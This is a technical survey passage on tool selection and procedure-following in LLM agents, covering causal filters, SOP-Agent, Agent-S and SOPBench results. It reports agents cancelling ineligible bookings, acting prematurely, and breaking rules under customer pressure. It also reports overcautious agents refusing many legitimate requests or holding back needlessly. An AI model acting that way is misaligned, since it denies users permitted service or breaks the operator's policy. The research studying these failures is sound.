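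Real models don't decline this reliably. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models correctly handled 80.2% of BFCL's unanswerable requests on average, so they called an irrelevant function about one time in five. Error rates for open models reached 37.5%. In an example from *T-Lens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B called a body-mass-index function to calculate the area of a triangle.

A shortlist that lacks the needed function is particularly hard to handle, because the retriever fills it with similar functions. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such functions on five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. When a request was paired with a random function, the models called it at most 0.16% of the time. When the function did the wrong thing but accepted exactly the details in the request, they called it in 11% to 42% of cases.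 For example, a user might ask whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, when the only function checks Nintendo games and takes a title and a region. With four more matching details, the models called the wrong function in 40% to 90% of cases.

To test whether the matching details caused these calls, Liu and colleagues replaced one of the function's arguments with something the user hadn't mentioned. Qwen3-8B, one of the models, then made 58% fewer calls. An agent would be prone to the same mistake with the airline's functions. If a customer gives her reservation number and asks to cancel the hotel she booked with her flight, the agent might call `cancel_reservation` because it takes that number. A flight cancellation that the policy forbids may be even harder to decline, because the function matches both the request and its details.

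Telling the model that it may decline helps only partly. Adding "If none of the tools can be used, point it out" to the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's wrong calls from 30% to 20%, and from 82% to 66% with the four extra details. On another set, letting the model reason first lowered them from 47% to 31%. Size didn't help consistently, since a 32-billion-parameter version made more wrong calls than the smaller ones. Lee's test of forced names showed that putting "None" on the list isn't enough either.

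Training had a much larger effect. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of declining, it made wrong calls in 1% to 4% of similar cases. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a simpler method, which adds function definitions to training conversations that never use them. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored nearly twice as high as its predecessor on BFCL's unanswerable requests.

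A developer has to test both abilities, because a model that always declines would score perfectly on Liu and colleagues' requests. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) averages accuracy on requests that need a call and requests that don't, so a model that always declines gets only 50%. A system can be good at choosing functions but poor at declining. The system in *REFLEX* chose the right BFCL function 98.4% of the time, but in a separate test of 100 cases, it was right only 52% of the time about whether any function applied. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.78, so blocking calls with confidence below 0.7 would have missed many of them.

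An agent that declines because nothing fits should search again if the retriever missed a function that exists, and tell the customer if the catalogue has no such function. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) examined 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 failed when it had to search for functions but completed when it received the right ones. In three, the agent noticed that it hadn't found what it needed and stopped, and in eight it went ahead with the wrong functions.

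The function retriever could also report when it finds no good match, instead of always returning its best five functions. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests this for documents, with a search tool that returns a short message when it finds nothing reliable. To do the same, a function retriever would need to detect when its best five are poor matches.

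## Relevant functions or functions usable now: ToolChoiceConfusion and ToolMenuBench

A function can match a request well and still be the wrong one to call next, like `cancel_reservation` before the agent has found the customer's reservation. Two June 2026 studies by the independent researchers Rahul Suresh Babu and Laxmipriya Ganesh Iyer test function lists that account for the order of calls. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) introduces a filter that shows the model only the next function the task needs. *ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tests the same filter with more models and larger catalogues. The filter worked much better than the full list in both studies, but it used information that the models did not have.

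### Relevant, executable and needed

Babu and Iyer distinguish three properties a function can have at a given step:

- It is relevant if its name or description has to do with the request.
- It is executable if the agent already has all the information the function requires.
- It is needed if it is executable and also lies on a path from the current situation to the user's goal. The papers call such functions "causally sufficient" or "causally necessary".

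To tell these apart, the program needs a contract for each function, written as

$$t_i = (d_i, R_i, E_i, c_i, \rho_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is the description, $R_i$ the set of variables the function requires, and $E_i$ the set it produces. The cost $c_i$ and the risk level $\rho_i$ are optional. The state $s_t$ is the set of variables known at step $t$, so a function is executable when $R_i \subseteq s_t$. After the agent calls function $a_t$, the program adds what that function produces:

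$$s_{t+1} = s_t \cup E_{a_t}.$$

The task is complete when the state contains every variable in the goal $g$. The filter checks only whether a variable is known, not its value. For example, it can register that the agent has looked up a customer's insurance, but not that the customer has none.

Planning programs have worked in a similar way since STRIPS, a 1971 system that searched for sequences of actions by comparing what each action required with what it changed. A planner of that kind would carry out the whole task, but Babu and Iyer use the search only to decide what to show the language model, which still makes the call and fills in the arguments.

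### Moving a dentist appointment

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes, "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM." The program starts with the variables `date`, `event_description` and `new_time`, and its goal is `event_updated`. The states and the solution come from the paper, and the contracts in this table add the remaining details for illustration.

| Function | Requires | Produces |
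|---|---|---|
| `search_events` | `date`, `event_description` | `event_id` |
| `update_event` | `event_id`, `new_time` | `event_updated` |
| `read_event` | `event_id` | `event_details` |
| `delete_event` | `event_id` | `event_deleted` |
| `create_event` | `date`, `event_description` | `event_created` |

All five functions are relevant to a calendar request. The program finds the next one with a breadth-first search, which checks every possible single call before any sequence of two:

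1. It tries each function that is executable at the start. `search_events` would add `event_id`, and `create_event` would add `event_created`. Neither reaches the goal.
2. It tries a second call from each of the resulting states. Once `event_id` is known, `update_event` would add `event_updated`, which is the goal.
3. It stops, because no shorter sequence can exist. The path is `search_events`, then `update_event`.
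4. It shows the model only `search_events`.

After the model calls that function, the program searches again from the new state and shows only `update_event`. If several paths are equally short, a fixed rule picks one. If there is no path, the program shows no function and the benchmark counts the task as failed.

A list of executable functions would also have included `create_event` at the first step. Calling it would leave the user with two dentist appointments.

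### Results of ToolChoiceConfusion

Babu and Iyer wrote 102 tasks about calendars, email and files, and a catalogue of 100 invented functions. Many of the functions were distractors, including near-duplicates such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`. Four models attempted every task with six kinds of function list, for a total of 2,448 runs. A program returned prepared results instead of running real functions, and each run could last at most six steps.

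The keyword lists contained the functions that shared the most words with the task. The "shortest path" list contained every function on the shortest path, including those for later steps. The table shows the average number of wrong calls and premature actions per task. A wrong call is any call other than the intended next one. A premature action is a call that writes, sends, updates, shares or deletes something before it is appropriate.

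| Functions shown | Average number | Success | Wrong calls | Premature actions | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 100.00 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 24,569 |
| Keyword top-5 | 5.00 | 0.61 | 2.36 | 0.03 | 4,407 |
| Keyword top-10 | 10.00 | 0.72 | 1.93 | 0.06 | 5,039 |
| Executable | 5.73 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 0.00 | 4,354 |
| Shortest path | 1.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2,555 |
| Next needed function (causal filter) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,405 |

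Three of the five shortened lists lowered success, so shortening a list isn't enough to raise it. Most of the benefit came from removing functions that weren't on the shortest path. Hiding the later steps as well added very little, since the models almost always called the right functions in the right order when they saw all of them.

The gain also depended heavily on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the four, completed 48% of tasks with the full list and 94% with the causal filter. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro went from 83% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's smaller model, Nova 2 Lite, completed every task even with all 100 functions in view, so the filter couldn't raise their success rates. For Sonnet 4, the main benefit was a drop in tokens per task from 24,858 to 1,819.

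With the full list, Nova 2 Lite completed every task but made 0.11 premature actions per task, or about 11 over the 102 tasks. The average for all four models was 0.03, or about 12 in 408 runs, so Nova 2 Lite made nearly all of them. It also made 1.10 wrong calls per task, which suggests that many "wrong" calls were harmless. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that counting only one path as correct may penalize valid alternatives.

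Success was 18 points lower with the list of executable functions than with the full list. This is odd, because the next function on the intended path is always executable, so the shorter list should never have left it out. A gap in the simulation may explain the result. As the paper describes it, the program returned a prepared result whenever one existed for that task and function, without checking that the required variables were known. An agent with the full list could therefore sometimes have skipped a lookup and still reached the goal, whereas the executable list would have hidden the later function until the agent did the lookup.

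### Results of ToolMenuBench

ToolMenuBench has 26,460 runs, covering 30 tasks, seven models, three catalogue sizes (25, 100 and 250 functions), six kinds of list and seven sets of distractors. The paper's main results come from the one set that mixes all types of distractor, so each row of this table is based on 630 runs.

| Functions shown | Average number | Success (%) | Wrong calls | Premature actions | Tokens per task |
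|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 125.00 | 32.1 | 2.78 | 0.04 | 56,062 |
| Keyword top-5 | 4.80 | 22.1 | 2.56 | 0.87 | 3,200 |
| Keyword top-10 | 9.54 | 22.4 | 2.59 | 0.63 | 5,356 |
| Executable | 25.95 | 24.0 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 13,522 |
| Any path to the goal | 26.24 | 24.0 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 13,697 |
| Next needed function (causal filter) | 0.99 | 85.7 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1,125 |

Agents made 0.87 premature actions per task when keyword lists showed them five functions, about twenty times as many as with the full list. This is the most worrying result for an agent with rules to follow. The words of a request probably match the final action better than the lookup that has to come first. If the list contains `update_event` but not `search_events`, a model that has to call a function will call `update_event` too early.

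ToolChoiceConfusion found at most a slight increase of this kind, but it counted only functions that change or send something. ToolMenuBench counts any function that the agent calls before its preconditions hold.

Success with the full list was also much lower than the 83% in the earlier study. The models and tasks differ, and the catalogue is larger on average. About a fifth of its functions were executable at a typical step, compared with 6% in the earlier study. The simulation also returns a failure when a function's requirements aren't met, so skipping a lookup no longer works. The papers don't separate the effects of these differences.

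In the six other sets, each with a single type of distractor, the causal filter was again the best method, with 84.4% to 90.6% success. This mainly confirms that the filter removes distractors, since a model that sees only one function can't be confused by others. Babu and Iyer instead describe the result as robustness to distractors.

### Why the full path scored 0.99 and then 24%

Both papers include a method called "full causal path", which scored 0.99 in ToolChoiceConfusion and 24.0% in ToolMenuBench. The ToolChoiceConfusion version lists only the functions on a single shortest path, 1.90 on average, while the ToolMenuBench version lists every function that may appear on some valid path, 26.24 on average.

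That small change in wording removes almost all of the filtering. Babu and Iyer define a valid path as a sequence in which every function has the information it requires and the final state contains the goal, so a valid path can include useless steps. If a valid path exists, adding any currently executable function to the start produces another valid path. The state only ever gains variables, so every later function still has what it requires and the sequence still ends at the goal. Every executable function therefore lies on some valid path. For example, an agent asked to move a dentist appointment could create a second appointment before moving the first, and the path would still be valid.

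The results fit this explanation. The "any path" list had only 0.29 more functions than the executable list, and the two had the same success rate and number of wrong calls. Babu and Iyer instead point out that the full path can expose functions before they are needed. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the list in the earlier study also included functions for later steps and worked almost perfectly. The causal filter is selective because it requires the shortest path.

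### Failures with one function in view

In ToolMenuBench, agents using the causal filter completed 85.7% of runs on average, but the rate differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite each completed all 90 of their runs, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B completed 86. Nova Premier completed 74.4%, Nova 2 Pro 67.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 62.2%. Those three models account for 86 of the 90 failures, although they almost always had just one function to choose from.

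The filter probably didn't cause the failures, since other models completed every task with it. General ability doesn't explain the difference either, because Nova 2 Lite did better than two larger models from the same company. Babu and Iyer mention that models differ in how they format calls, when they refuse and how sensitive they are to the wording of a prompt, but don't say which of these caused the failures. The three models made more than one wrong call per task on average. A model that called only the function shown could hardly make that many, so the three models may have named functions outside the list, or the program may have counted unusable answers as wrong calls.

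Results from the same researchers' other papers also suggest a problem with the set-up. In ToolChoiceConfusion, Nova 2 Pro completed every task with the causal filter. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) forced a function call wherever the provider had a setting for it, and Sonnet 4.6 and Nova Premier completed every task that required an authorized action. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that forcing the call helped, but a developer who sees similar failures could try it where the agent doesn't also have to reply in words.

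### What the filter already knew

When the list contains only one function, the search program has already made the choice, and the model can only accept it. Coverage and selection accuracy in the earlier formula are then both close to 1 by design. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same 102 tasks, reports that with the hand-written contracts, the filter showed only the intended function at all 283 steps of the correct solutions.

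A program that always called the one function in view would therefore have completed every task, at least if the simulation ignores the arguments, as its description in ToolChoiceConfusion suggests. The 0.99 success rate shows that the models can follow such a list, but not that they choose better with fewer options.

The comparison with the full list is also uneven, because the filter had the contracts and the exact goal, while the model with the full list had only the user's request, the current state and the function definitions. Neither study gave the model the goal and the contracts along with the full list, which would have separated the value of this information from the value of hiding functions.

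The keyword results don't justify giving up on relevance either, because counting shared words is a weak way to find functions and neither study tested embeddings or a trained retriever. On an extended set of these tasks, Iyer and Babu found that a list of ten functions chosen by keyword contained the intended function at only 82% of steps. A retriever that also uses the earlier calls, like the one by Patel and colleagues, would be a much stronger competitor.

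### When the program has to guess the goal

Real users don't supply a goal such as `event_updated`. In *GIST-CMTF*, Babu and Shukla (2026) tested what happens when the program has to infer the goal. They used 120 requests, a catalogue of 32 functions and seven models. Some requests were clear and others were vague, such as "take care of this email", which could mean answering, archiving or deleting it.

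In one version, the filter always acted on the most probable goal. In another, it could instead show a clarification action, which asks the user what they want. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by five of the models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Full list | Filter, guessed goal | Filter, asks if unclear | Filter, correct goal given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5 | 88.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
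| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.2 | 89.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.2 | 77.5 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 25.8 | 68.3 | 89.2 | 100.0 |
| All seven models | 53.5 | 80.1 | 97.0 | 99.5 |

For Opus 4.8, the filter with a guessed goal was 9 points worse than no filter. When the guess is wrong, the list contains only functions that lead to the wrong result, so even a model that understands the request can't act on it. Across all models, the agent completed something the user hadn't asked for in 19.4% of the runs with a guessed goal, and in 46.8% of those with vague requests.

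Asking the user reduced the overall figure to 2.5%, but it led to an unnecessary question in 16.8% of the runs where the request was already clear. The test makes asking look easier than it is, because the simulated answer always clarifies the request, whereas a real customer might give another vague reply.

Sonnet 4.6 completed every task here with one function visible, which also suggests that its 62.2% in ToolMenuBench reflects that benchmark's set-up. The results for Opus 4.8 suggest that this kind of filter can improve the strongest models' accuracy only slightly, although it still saves tokens.

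### Imperfect contracts and recovery menus

Babu and Iyer acknowledge that the filter depends on good contracts, and Contract2Tool is their attempt to avoid writing contracts by hand. A language model drafts each contract from the function's definition, its documentation and records of earlier calls. A program then translates the draft into a fixed vocabulary of variables, but someone still has to define that vocabulary.

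With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 drafted from all this evidence, agents completed 98.0% of the tasks, compared with 99.0% for hand-written contracts and 77.5% for the full list. Contracts drafted from documentation alone were much less reliable. The resulting filter showed the intended function at 84.1% of steps, only a wrong function at 8.1%, and nothing at 7.8%. For example, several models' contracts listed the output of a calendar search as a list of events, but the next function required an `event_id`, so the filter found no connection between the two functions.

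Records of earlier calls solved this, because they show which variables were known before and after each call. But the records came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. A company's records would be messier and might contain no example of a rarely used function. Babu and Iyer also exclude Llama 3.3 70B from the averages because it almost never succeeded, even with hand-written contracts. They attribute these failures to an incompatibility in how the model makes calls.

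A single-function list also leaves the agent with no alternative when a call fails. Babu and Iyer suggest adding a small set of recovery functions in that case, and also when the program is unsure of the current state or finds no path. ToolMenuBench lists possible entries for such a menu, including retrying, asking the user, passing the case to someone else and giving up, but leaves testing them to future work. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) instead describes a program that detects a failure, diagnoses it, tries a repair and checks the result. The simulations in both filter studies return fixed results, so they give little idea of how often a real agent would need either remedy.

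### Checks that the shortest path skips

A search for the shortest path leaves out every check that the contracts don't require. If the contract for `cancel_reservation` required only a reservation number, the filter would lead the agent straight from finding the reservation to cancelling it, and would never show the function that checks the insurance. Iyer and Babu included 20 tasks with this kind of shortcut in a set of 80, and the causal filter showed the risky function too early in all 20. They fixed this by adding an authorization, such as a confirmed recipient, to the contract of each risky function.

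An airline could likewise require `insurance_status` for a cancellation. The agent would then have to look up the status, but the filter would offer the cancellation function whatever the status was, because it checks only whether the status is known. To enforce the policy, the developer would need a variable such as `cancellation_permitted`, which the program sets only if the customer qualifies.

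Even this creates a problem when she isn't eligible. The contract for the eligibility check specifies that it produces `cancellation_permitted`, so after a negative result the search would find the same path and offer the check again. The method needs another way to end the task, because its goal is a completed cancellation and the correct outcome is a refusal. Iyer and Babu's version stops and requests outside help when no trusted function can supply an authorization, but that is different from establishing that the cancellation should be refused.

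The filter also doesn't affect which appointment, customer or reservation the agent acts on. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave five models 60 tasks with possible mix-ups, such as two people named Alex. No model chose a wrong function, but the agents acted on the wrong person or record in 25.7% of runs with the causal filter and 26.0% without it. These agents had to act, so they couldn't ask which Alex the user meant.

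When the agents could hold back when the target was unclear, they made no such mistakes, but they completed only 31.7% of the tasks instead of about 74%. In 60% of all runs, they held back even though the available information identified the right target.

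## Written procedures as the source of the list: SOP-Agent and Agent-S

Many organisations have standard operating procedures (SOPs), which are step-by-step instructions for how staff should handle each type of case. Under an airline's cancellation procedure, staff might have to open the reservation, check the fare and the insurance, and only then cancel or refuse. Babu and Iyer's causal filter could skip such checks because it looks for the shortest path. A program that takes its list of permitted functions from the procedure can make the agent carry out whatever checks the procedure's author included.

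### SOP-Agent: only the next steps are available

*SOP-AGENT* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents a procedure as a decision graph. Each node is an action, usually with a function attached. Each edge has a condition, either "always" or "if" followed by a test in ordinary language. The procedure's author writes the graph as indented text and can use labels to loop back to earlier steps.

A simplified graph for the airline, which is not one of the paper's examples, could look like this:

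- Always: call `get_reservation_details`.
  - If the policy allows the cancellation: call `cancel_reservation`.
    - Always: call `send_refund_notice`.
  - If the policy forbids it: call `send_refusal`.

At each step, the program offers the model only the functions directly below the current node, with their conditions. At the start, the only function is `get_reservation_details`, so the model can't cancel a reservation before opening it. It can then call `cancel_reservation` or `send_refusal`. The program infers from the call which condition the model evaluated as true and moves to that node.

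This saves queries to the model. A more obvious method would first ask which conditions hold and then query the model again for each matching branch's function call, so three matching branches would take four queries. When every branch has a different function, one query is enough.

The shortcut doesn't work when two branches begin with the same function, or when two have no function. Suppose the airline gives a voucher if it cancelled the flight and a refund if the customer cancels within 24 hours. Both branches start with `cancel_reservation`, so the call wouldn't show which branch the model chose. In such cases the program offers placeholder functions with names like `explore_subtree_A` and `explore_subtree_B`. The model picks a placeholder, then supplies the arguments for the real function in response to a second query.

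When several conditions hold at once, the program works depth-first, following one branch to the end before starting the next. If the airline owes a customer money for both her ticket and her baggage, the agent finishes every step of the ticket refund first.

The graph fixes the order of the steps, but the model still evaluates the conditions. Once the reservation is open, `cancel_reservation` and `send_refusal` are both available. The gpt-4o-mini agent that cancelled an ineligible booking could make the same mistake with this graph.

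### Results for SOP-Agent

Ye and colleagues compared SOP-Agent with several other agents, mostly using GPT-4. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent, and MetaGPT is a group of agents that work together on software. The figures are the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Task | Compared with | Other agent | SOP-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, no worked examples | AutoGPT | 48.5 | 80.6 |
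| ALFWorld, with worked examples | ReAct | 84.3 | 88.8 |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several Wikipedia articles | ReAct | 44.8 | 46.4 |
| MBPP, short programming problems | MetaGPT | 87.7 | 89.5 |
| Cleaning data sets | AutoGPT | 87.5 | 100 |
| Customer service, exact sequence of calls | ReAct | 67.4 | 99.8 |

For ALFWorld, Ye and colleagues wrote a procedure with a good strategy for each type of household task, including the advice to search the most likely places first. The other agents had no such strategy, so the results don't separate the effect of good advice from the effect of having fewer functions. With worked examples, SOP-Agent succeeded in six more of the 134 games than ReAct.

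SOP-Agent also didn't always follow the procedure. Without worked examples, it completed only 55.6% of the tasks that required examining an object under a desk lamp. It tended to pick up the lamp, although the procedure specified the object. Both actions use the function `take`, so the list allowed either.

The customer-service test is closest to the airline's problem. It has 50 procedures from five industries, including food delivery and banking, and each agent ran every procedure 100 times with varying function results. ReAct received the same procedures as bulleted text. Nine of SOP-Agent's 5,000 runs failed. In six of them, the model chose a branch that contradicted the information it had, and in the other three it invented a function even though it had a short list to choose from.

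The 99.8% probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. The functions took no arguments, so the test excluded wrong arguments, a common cause of failure on τ-bench. Ye and colleagues also revised the procedures by hand until SOP-Agent could follow them in test runs, and they acknowledge that this biases the comparison. They didn't test an agent that saw one step at a time but could call every function, so it is unclear how much restricting the functions contributed.

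Small revisions to the wording raised the share of correct runs from 84% to 98% for one procedure, which handles customers whose phone or internet service has failed. The draft used the phrase "if the line is operational", but the function returned a "connection status", so the revised version uses that term. Another condition in the draft referred to a detected interruption, which the model could confuse with the result of an earlier check for outages in the area.

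These procedures also contain each condition in a form that a program could evaluate, for example that `authentication_status` must be "failed". A program that evaluated the conditions and offered only the matching branch could have prevented the six wrong turns. For the airline, the model would still have to judge a customer's reason for cancelling.

### Agent-S: write first, match afterwards

*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) reverses the order. Like the household planners described earlier, it uses select-then-mapping, in which a program replaces whatever action the model writes with the closest entry in a fixed table. This table, the Global Action Repository, holds the actions from all procedures and the information each action needs. Kulkarni works at the online retailer Flipkart, and the system handles sellers' problems with their accounts and products.

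The system uses language models in three roles. The state model reads the procedure and a record of the session so far, and writes the next action. An embedding model, e5-base-v2, then finds the entry with the highest cosine similarity to that action. The action model fills in the details, for example by wording a question or extracting the arguments for a function. The user model checks whether the seller's reply contains what the agent asked for.

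One of the procedures explains to sellers why the company has blocked a listing, which is a product they offer for sale. A session could run like this:

1. The state model writes "check user status". The program finds the matching entry and calls its function, which returns "active".
2. The state model writes "ask user to provide listing id", and the action model turns this into a polite question. The seller replies "how to find it". The user model marks the step as failed because the reply contains no ID.
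3. The state model writes "seek external knowledge". The action model turns the seller's reply into a search query, the program shows her the answer, and the agent asks for the ID again.
4. The agent checks the listing's status. If the listing were active or inactive, the agent would send a standard message and stop. This one is blocked, so it looks up the reason.
5. The reason isn't what the procedure calls a "seller state change", which would end the session with an explanation. The agent therefore checks whether the listing can be reactivated.
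6. It can, so the agent sends a message about reactivation and creates a ticket. Otherwise, it would look up a reason code and inform the seller.

The state model also selects which action to repeat after an error. In Kulkarni's examples, it repeated a status check that had failed for technical reasons, but went back to the question to the seller when the check returned "invalid listing id". If an action repeats more than twice, the program ends the session.

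Kulkarni tested three procedures in 220 synthetic sessions with 1,221 steps. GPT-4o-mini chose the right next step 97.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 56.5%. Both models had the same procedures and table of actions, so the table can't make up for a model that follows the procedure badly. Sessions averaged 5.5 steps, so if errors were independent, 97.8% accuracy per step would mean a mistake in about one session in nine. The true share is probably lower, because Kulkarni counted every later step as wrong once the model had ignored a failed step.

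The results contain no evidence that the matching helps. Kulkarni seems to have judged the action the model wrote rather than the entry the program selected, and didn't test a version that picks directly from the table. The paper also reports good results from live sessions within the company, but gives no figures.

### When the nearest action is the wrong one

Agent-S always uses the best match as the next action, and Kulkarni describes no minimum similarity. Suppose a seller pleads for a listing that can't be reactivated, and the state model writes "reactivate the listing" anyway. The procedure contains no such action, and the nearest entry might be "show message reactivation". The agent would then send the message meant for sellers whose listings can be reactivated.

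Requiring a minimum similarity would reject proposals that resemble nothing in the table, but this one would probably pass. Entries with opposite meanings can also look alike. The blocked-listing procedure contains both "show message listing inactive" and "show message active listing", which share three of their four words.

A mismatch could defeat a security check. In Kulkarni's procedure for changing an email address, a seller who still has access to the old address must enter a code sent there and later another sent to the new address. The list entries for these two steps differ in little more than the words "old" and "new". If the state model wrote "send a code to verify the email" and the program chose the second entry, the agent would confirm only that the person controls the new address, a check that someone who had broken into the account could pass.

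These mismatches are hypothetical, but the design does little to prevent them. The program searches the whole table, including actions that belong to later steps or other procedures. SOP-Agent's list would exclude most of those. Agent-S limits the agent to actions that exist, but their order still depends on what the state model writes.

### SOPBench: few bad calls, many missed checks

Many agents get the order of the steps wrong, according to *SOPBench*, a benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues (2025). It has 167 functions and over 900 tasks in seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a hotel and a motor-vehicle office. Each task centres on one service function that has conditions attached. To schedule a driving test, for example, the customer must be at least 16 and must have passed the knowledge test. The agent has to verify each condition with another function before it calls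 the service function.

A rule may set a single condition, require all of several conditions, accept any one of several, or require the agent to verify several in a fixed order. The test generator varies which conditions are true, so the same request is sometimes permitted and sometimes forbidden. The agent reads the rules as text, while a separate program runs the same rules as code and produces the correct outcome.

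To pass, the agent must make no call whose conditions are unmet, leave the database in the correct state, and complete the required checks before calling the service function. An agent that guesses correctly without checking fails the last requirement, though τ-bench would often pass it.

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the errors that models made on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had five areas and 663 tasks. Models most often skipped a required check or made it in the wrong order. The second most common error was misjudging whether the service function was permitted, and the third was leaving the database in the wrong final state. Errors in the function calls themselves were rare.

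GPT-4o passed 69.1% of these tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.2%, and five other models between 31% and 44%. The reasoning model o1 was tested only on the healthcare tasks and passed 91.5% of them, compared with 73.9% for GPT-4o. When Li and colleagues compared how models handled more conditions, all except GPT-4o passed fewer tasks. But GPT-4o was easily persuaded to break the rules. Its pass rate on a set of healthcare tasks fell from 81.7% to 53.0% when a simulated customer kept pressing it to carry out the request.

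Li and colleagues also tested an ideal shortlist, which showed the model only the requested function and those needed for its checks, instead of all 18 to 30 functions in the area and their rules. Every model except GPT-4o improved markedly. The shortlist also left out the rules for the other functions, so the models had less to read as well as fewer functions to choose from. Li and colleagues could build it only because they knew which checks each task required, but a company with a procedure that links its functions to their checks could build one too.

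### The same procedures with newer models

Newer models still have trouble when a procedure contains many conditions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 SOPBench tasks from each of the seven areas, and measured how many permitted requests it completed and how many forbidden ones it left undone.

| How the procedure reaches the agent | Permitted requests completed (%) | Forbidden requests blocked (%) |
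|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91 | 32 |
| As text in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| A second model judges every call | 24 | 98 |
| A program checks every call | 90 | 98 |

With the procedure in its prompt, the agent seldom broke the rules but refused many legitimate requests. It completed 87% of permitted requests when the procedure had the fewest conditions, but only 18% when it had ten or more. An airline using this agent would refuse most valid requests from customers with complicated cases.

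In the last setup, a program compares each proposed call with the procedure before running it. If a check is missing, the program rejects the call and returns a message such as "call check_policy first". This doesn't shorten the list, since the model can still see and propose every function, but a function can't run until its conditions hold. Even with the most conditions, the agent completed at least 77% of permitted requests and the program blocked at least 92% of forbidden ones.

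Xiao and colleagues built their rules from the same published procedures that the benchmark uses for grading. The high blocking rate therefore shows that they translated those procedures accurately, but it is weaker evidence that the approach would work for an airline with an ambiguous handbook.

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) left every function available and changed only what the model reads. They translated each SOPBench procedure into a program written in ordinary words, with instructions for checking each condition. One version showed the model the whole program, and another showed it only the part it was working on, about 570 characters instead of roughly 10,000. The table shows the percentage of 125 banking tasks that each model passed, for four of the six models they tested.

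| Model | Original text | Whole program | Current part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

DeepSeek's improvement came almost entirely from better refusals. It correctly handled 68.6% of the 86 forbidden requests with the original text and all of them when it saw only the current part. Its results on permitted requests hardly changed.

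The two weaker models did worse when they saw only the current part. GPT-4o-mini often kept checking conditions after completing the request. In 19 of its 64 failures, the database was correct and the model had broken no rule except the required sequence of calls. Counting these as successes would raise its pass rate only to 64.0%, below the 75.2% it reached with the whole program.

Yu and colleagues then separated the effect of pointing out the current part of the program from the effect of hiding the rest. Over 819 tasks in all seven areas, DeepSeek passed 88.2% with the whole program, 91.0% with the current part placed above the whole program, and 92.9% with the current part alone. More than half of the gain therefore came from pointing out the current part. SOP-Agent also presents one step at a time, so some of its advantage over ReAct may have the same cause.

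These scores leave out nine of the original 134 banking tasks. No earlier agent had passed any of the nine, and Yu and colleagues traced some of these failures to faults in the benchmark's simulator. If all nine count as failures, DeepSeek's best score is 86.6%.

### Learning the graph from experience

*Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, mainly from Google) describes a way to build such a graph without writing it all by hand. The nodes are functions, reasoning steps or states of the task. Each edge connects a node to one that may follow, with notes on when to take that edge, how to proceed and what to avoid.

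While the agent works, the program finds the graph node that matches the agent's last action and collects everything within two steps of that node. A language model turns this part of the graph into advice for the current situation, and the agent reads the advice before choosing its next action. The agent can still call any function.

The graph improves between batches of training tasks:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with the current graph.
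2. A language model compares successful and failed attempts, and proposes nodes and edges to add or delete.
3. The agent tries the revised graph on a separate set of tasks. The program keeps the revision if the average score is at least as high as before.
4. If the score falls, the program restores the old graph and records the failed revision, so that the language model can avoid proposing it again.

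Lu and colleagues compared Procedural Graphs with plain ReAct and six methods that store past experience in other ways, using four recent models and six benchmarks. Procedural Graphs came first or joint first in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on τ-bench, the agent completed 80.0% of tasks, compared with 73.0% for the best alternative and 72.2% for plain ReAct. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ALFWorld, it completed 93.3%, compared with 91.8% for the best alternative and 86.6% for plain ReAct. Many of these differences are individually small enough to be due to chance, but they are so consistent that chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

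A graph learned from scores may omit steps that the policy requires but the scores don't measure. For example, τ-bench doesn't check for the customer's confirmation, so the language model could delete that step, and the program would keep the revision as long as the score didn't fall. A company that learns its graph this way needs a test that penalizes every violation it cares about, or a person to compare the graph with the policy.

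### Writing the graph and handling what it leaves out

Ye and colleagues list the need to write procedures by hand as a limitation of SOP-Agent. Their customer-service procedures average only 12 nodes each, and GPT wrote the first drafts, but people still had to correct the logic and wording. *SOP-Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark with a nearly identical name, required even more work. Domain experts wrote every procedure, checked the data and tested the function code.

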